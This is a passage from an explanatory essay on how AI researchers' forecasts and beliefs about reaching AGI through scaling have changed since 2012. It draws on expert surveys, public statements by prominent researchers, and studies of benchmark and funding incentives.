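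### What experts expected in 2012 and 2013

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a survey to 549 people, and 170 answered (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

| Group | Asked | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) |
| Participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford, December 2012 | 111 | 72 (65%) |
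| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 (10%) |
| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 (29%) |

About two thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted. Attendees of the AGI conferences alone gave 42 per cent of the answers, and most of them already wanted to build a general thinking machine. The philosophers tended to be sceptical, and Dreyfus had been a main speaker at their conference. The survey is therefore a poor guide to what ordinary machine-learning researchers thought.

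The first question asked which approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked. These are some of the results:

| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine several mental abilities) | 42.0% |
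| Algorithms revealed by neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

About ten percentage points more respondents chose cognitive science than faster hardware, but they could choose both, and choosing hardware didn't mean they thought it was enough. Kurzweil, for example, could have chosen hardware, neuroscience and several other options without contradicting himself.

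Müller and Bostrom warned that the options "are not of much significance". They asked the question partly to make people think about what the task involved before giving a date. Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. 17.8 per cent said that no method would ever contribute, but only 4.1 per cent said that the chance of such a machine would never reach 50 per cent.

The typical respondent expected an even chance that machines could do most jobs by 2040, and the typical highly cited author expected the same by 2050. Voters at a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary were less hopeful. Of the 123 people who voted, 41 per cent thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said "never". But simulating every aspect of intelligence is harder than doing most jobs, so the difference doesn't prove that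 opinion had shifted.

Müller and Bostrom found no relevant link between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. Hardware was improving on a fairly predictable schedule, so one might expect the people who named faster hardware to have given earlier dates. But only about 63 people named it, so the survey could easily have missed a weak link.

### Doubts about scaling in 2025

In March 2025 AAAI (2025), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers, together with a survey of 475 people. Two thirds of those surveyed worked mainly at universities, 19 per cent did research at companies, and about a fifth were students. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to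 produce AGI. (The headline mentions only language models, but the question covered every current approach.)

The 76 per cent may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because they could choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55 per cent chose reasoning, and 31 per cent chose robots and other AI with a body. If the questions about AGI were as popular as those about reasoning, the 76 per cent would be about 200 people with a particular interest in the subject.

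The drop from 37 per cent in the first survey to 24 per cent in the second does not show that researchers lost confidence in hardware, because the questions were different. The earlier question was about what would help, and the later one was about whether existing approaches would be enough. A person could have chosen "faster hardware" in 2012 and "unlikely" in 2025 without changing their mind. The surveys also differed in their respondents, definitions and sampling.

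It is also unclear what "current approaches" included. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as reasoning models were appearing. Some respondents may have counted these models as a current approach, and others as the kind of new idea that scaling lacked. The survey also predates the results on unfamiliar games and research mathematics described above, so it can't show how many people those results have persuaded.

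In the AAAI survey, 61.8 per cent of respondents still thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic methods, the older kind that use explicit rules and logic. It is hard to know what half means here, because symbolic methods can be combined with neural networks, as when a network writes a short program and runs it to check an answer.

A larger survey gives better evidence of change because it repeated its questions. Katja Grace and her colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In autumn 2023, the combined forecast of 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given the same chance by 2060. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and probably explains a good part of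 the change. Researchers can expect AGI sooner and still doubt that scaling is enough, since they may expect somebody to find the missing ideas soon.

### The people who argued in 2012

Kurzweil kept his dates but partly changed his reasons for them. In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he still expected human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. He now relied on large neural networks trained with ever more computing power, whereas in 2001 he had counted on brain science.

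Goertzel also kept most of his position. In a 2023 paper, he argued that improving language models step by step would not produce human-level AGI with any realistic amount of compute, though such models could become parts of a larger system. This is close to his old point about fitting components together. Even so, in 2024 he thought AGI could plausibly arrive within three to eight years.

Chomsky's last major statement on the subject was an essay in the *New York Times* in March 2023, written with two colleagues. He had a stroke that June and has said little in public since. The three argued that ChatGPT could describe and predict but not explain, which was his complaint about statistics in 2011. They also claimed that such a program might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone. Readers who tried the sentence on ChatGPT soon reported that it gave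 the right meaning. The example was poor, but Chomsky's main objection, which is about what counts as science, doesn't depend on it.

Norvig moved much further. In October 2023 he and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, another researcher at Google, argued that AGI had already arrived in its most important respects. They compared the leading language models to ENIAC, a slow and awkward machine from 1945 that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. AAAI lists Norvig as a contributor to its chapter on AGI, which reported the doubts about scaling. He and the doubters may disagree more about what counts as AGI than about what the models can do.

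Deutsch still says that language models are not AGIs, but he has accepted a test. At an award ceremony in Berlin in September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Deutsch whether a future model would convince him if it worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain which problems it had chosen and why. Deutsch said it would. Solving a famous conjecture that someone else supplied would not be enough for him, because he thinks choosing the problem is part of creating an explanation.

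In March 2022 Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", and the models then improved a great deal. By July 2025 he was arguing that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally proved him right, because they did better when they could write and run programs. Programs are made of variables and rules, which he had always said neural networks needed. His point about tools is reasonable, but a network that learns to write a correct program for a new problem has also learned something he expected to be difficult, so both sides can cite the result as evidence.

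Karpathy has changed his mind most clearly. In 2012 he suspected that a machine would need years of experience and a way to act on the world before it could understand a photograph. In an interview in October 2025, he said that early attempts to build agents, including one he worked on at OpenAI, came too soon because networks first had to learn from huge amounts of text. He still put AGI about a decade away, partly because models couldn't keep learning after their training ended. He also thought that better data, hardware and algorithms had all contributed to progress, and that none was clearly the most important.

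### Disagreement among the builders

Sutton doesn't consider large language models an example of "The Bitter Lesson", though people often cite his essay as the argument for them. In an interview in September 2025, he objected that they imitate what people have written and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. He thought they depend heavily on human knowledge, so he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. By the essay's reasoning, language models may be another method that works well for a while.

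Ilya Sutskever helped build AlexNet and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, so it was surprising when he told Patel in November 2025 that scaling was no longer the main source of progress. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he described an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research from 2026, all give or take a few years. He thought models needed to learn from far fewer examples, as people do.

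Some readers took this to mean that scaling had stopped working. Sutskever then explained that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). Deutsch could have said almost the same in 2012, though Sutskever was talking about machines that could already do far more than those of 2012.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagreed. In a February 2026 interview, he said he still believed, as he had in 2017, that progress depends mainly on a few things, such as the amount of compute, the quantity and quality of the data, and the length of training. He thought clever new techniques mattered much less. In his view, reinforcement learning fit the same pattern, because its results also improve steadily with more training. He expected machines to match the best human experts within a few years.

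Yann LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company that trains models on video and other sensory data to learn how the physical world behaves. In 2026 he was still saying that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. LeCun has spent his career on neural networks, and he thinks language models are learning the wrong thing. His objection is separate from the old argument over whether to use neural networks or hand-written rules.

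The disagreement used to be between futurists and researchers, but researchers now disagree among themselves. Amodei, Sutskever, Sutton and LeCun have all built or studied learning systems for many years, and they differ on how much more progress current methods will bring.

### Why did the same results persuade so few people?

One reason is that people seldom said what would prove them wrong. When Marcus remarked that a better ladder won't necessarily reach the moon, he didn't say how much progress would make him reconsider. Supporters of the opposite view, that the missing ideas will follow soon once the hardware is ready, don't say how soon, so they could still hold it after another ten years of failure.

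In 2002 Kurzweil made a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a strict version of the Turing test by 2029. At the end of 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, that AI would manage fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film and writing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs. Bets like these are useful because both sides have to agree in advance on what would count as winning.

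Researchers can keep a general position even when a specific claim fails. In January 2022 LeCun said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. By 2023 language models were answering questions like this correctly. LeCun could fairly reply that the example was only an illustration, and that models still lack a reliable grasp of physics. But if several such predictions fail, the argument behind them should lose some credibility.

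Another reason is that "scaling" took on a broader meaning. In 2020 it mostly meant training a larger network on more text. By 2026 Amodei could include reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, while Sutskever could treat the search for better ways to learn as something different. Whether o1 was a success for scaling or for a new idea depends on the definition. The model needed both, so its success gave neither side a reason to change its mind.

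The standards for thinking also changed. After machines passed the trophy-and-suitcase test, its designers decided that it didn't measure common sense, and Chollet has replaced his puzzles twice. Replacing a test is reasonable when people find a shortcut, but someone who replaces every test that machines pass will never have to admit that a machine can think. Norvig lowered his standard, counting a machine as general although it still made mistakes that no adult would. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports little agreement about what AGI means and no clear way to measure it.

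### Who could afford to test an idea?

Researchers' beliefs also depend on which experiments they see. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces part of the present situation to the late 1980s, when the US government, tired of funding AI projects that failed to deliver, pushed the field towards *benchmarks*, standard sets of examples on which anyone could compare programs' accuracy. This let researchers make progress without agreeing on a theory of intelligence.

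Benchmarks helped change researchers' minds about deep learning in 2012. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma, and that it took "striking results on a benchmark the community broadly understood" to overcome it. He thinks the change might have taken many more years without ImageNet. So researchers can change their minds quickly when they see a large result on a test they already trust.

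Machine-learning papers used to include learning curves, which show how accurate a program is after a given number of examples and so reward methods that learn from little data. According to Koch and Peterson, tables that list only accuracy have largely replaced these curves. Brooks and Sutskever both complained that networks need far more examples than people do, but researchers have less reason to fix this when papers seldom measure it.

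Research on other methods, such as support vector machines (which separate categories by finding the widest gap between them), stayed roughly constant after 2013 while neural-network research grew rapidly. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to career incentives. They write, in a passage quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), that when only record accuracy earns a prestigious publication, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". Many of the records may also mean little. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should value ideas over scores, points out that random differences between training runs can be larger than the gains researchers report.

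Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, measured how researchers responded. They followed 5,359 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences between 2003 and 2012, and used a language program to score how closely each person's papers in a given year resembled their earlier ones. After 2013, researchers who scored ten points higher on the 100-point scale published about 0.28 more papers a year, but their papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations. This citation gap was close to zero until 2015 and grew later, so researchers who carried on as before had little sign in the first few years that they were making a mistake.

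Bao and colleagues also found that previously successful researchers, mostly those who published a lot, changed direction more slowly. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with about three more points of similarity, while ranking at the top for citations rather than the bottom was associated with only one or two. When the group compared matched pairs of researchers, the difference in citations was too small to rule out chance. The study measures what people worked on, which isn't always what they believed.

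Large-scale experiments became too expensive for universities. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation was the "path of least resistance", because it guaranteed some improvement, whereas nobody could predict an intellectual breakthrough. AAAI notes that more researchers now work for companies, where they can get the hardware they need.

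Koch and Peterson go too far when they say that deep learning took over "not because of any major intellectual advancement". AlexNet needed some new ideas, and the transformer was a major advance by most estimates. They also can't show that any of the neglected methods would have done better with the same funding. They concede that those methods could not use graphics cards or large datasets nearly as well, which is a good reason to prefer neural networks.

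Their evidence does help explain why the argument has been so hard to settle. In 2012 a student could prove most of the field wrong with two graphics cards. Someone who now believes that a completely different design would beat the transformer at the scale of Grok 4 would need hundreds of millions of dollars to prove it. Smaller experiments are often useful, but a supporter of the transformer can always reply that the advantage would disappear at a larger scale. The companies that could run the full experiment have already invested in the transformer, so they have little reason to try.

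Chollet told Koch and Peterson that he expected researchers to explore new directions once the current approach stopped producing progress. Sutskever thinks it is time to start, and in his interview with Patel he described his new firm, Safe Superintelligence, as "squarely an age of research company". Although the firm has raised $3 billion, he pointed out that even the first transformers needed no more than 64 graphics cards, so a new idea doesn't have to be tested first on the largest computer.
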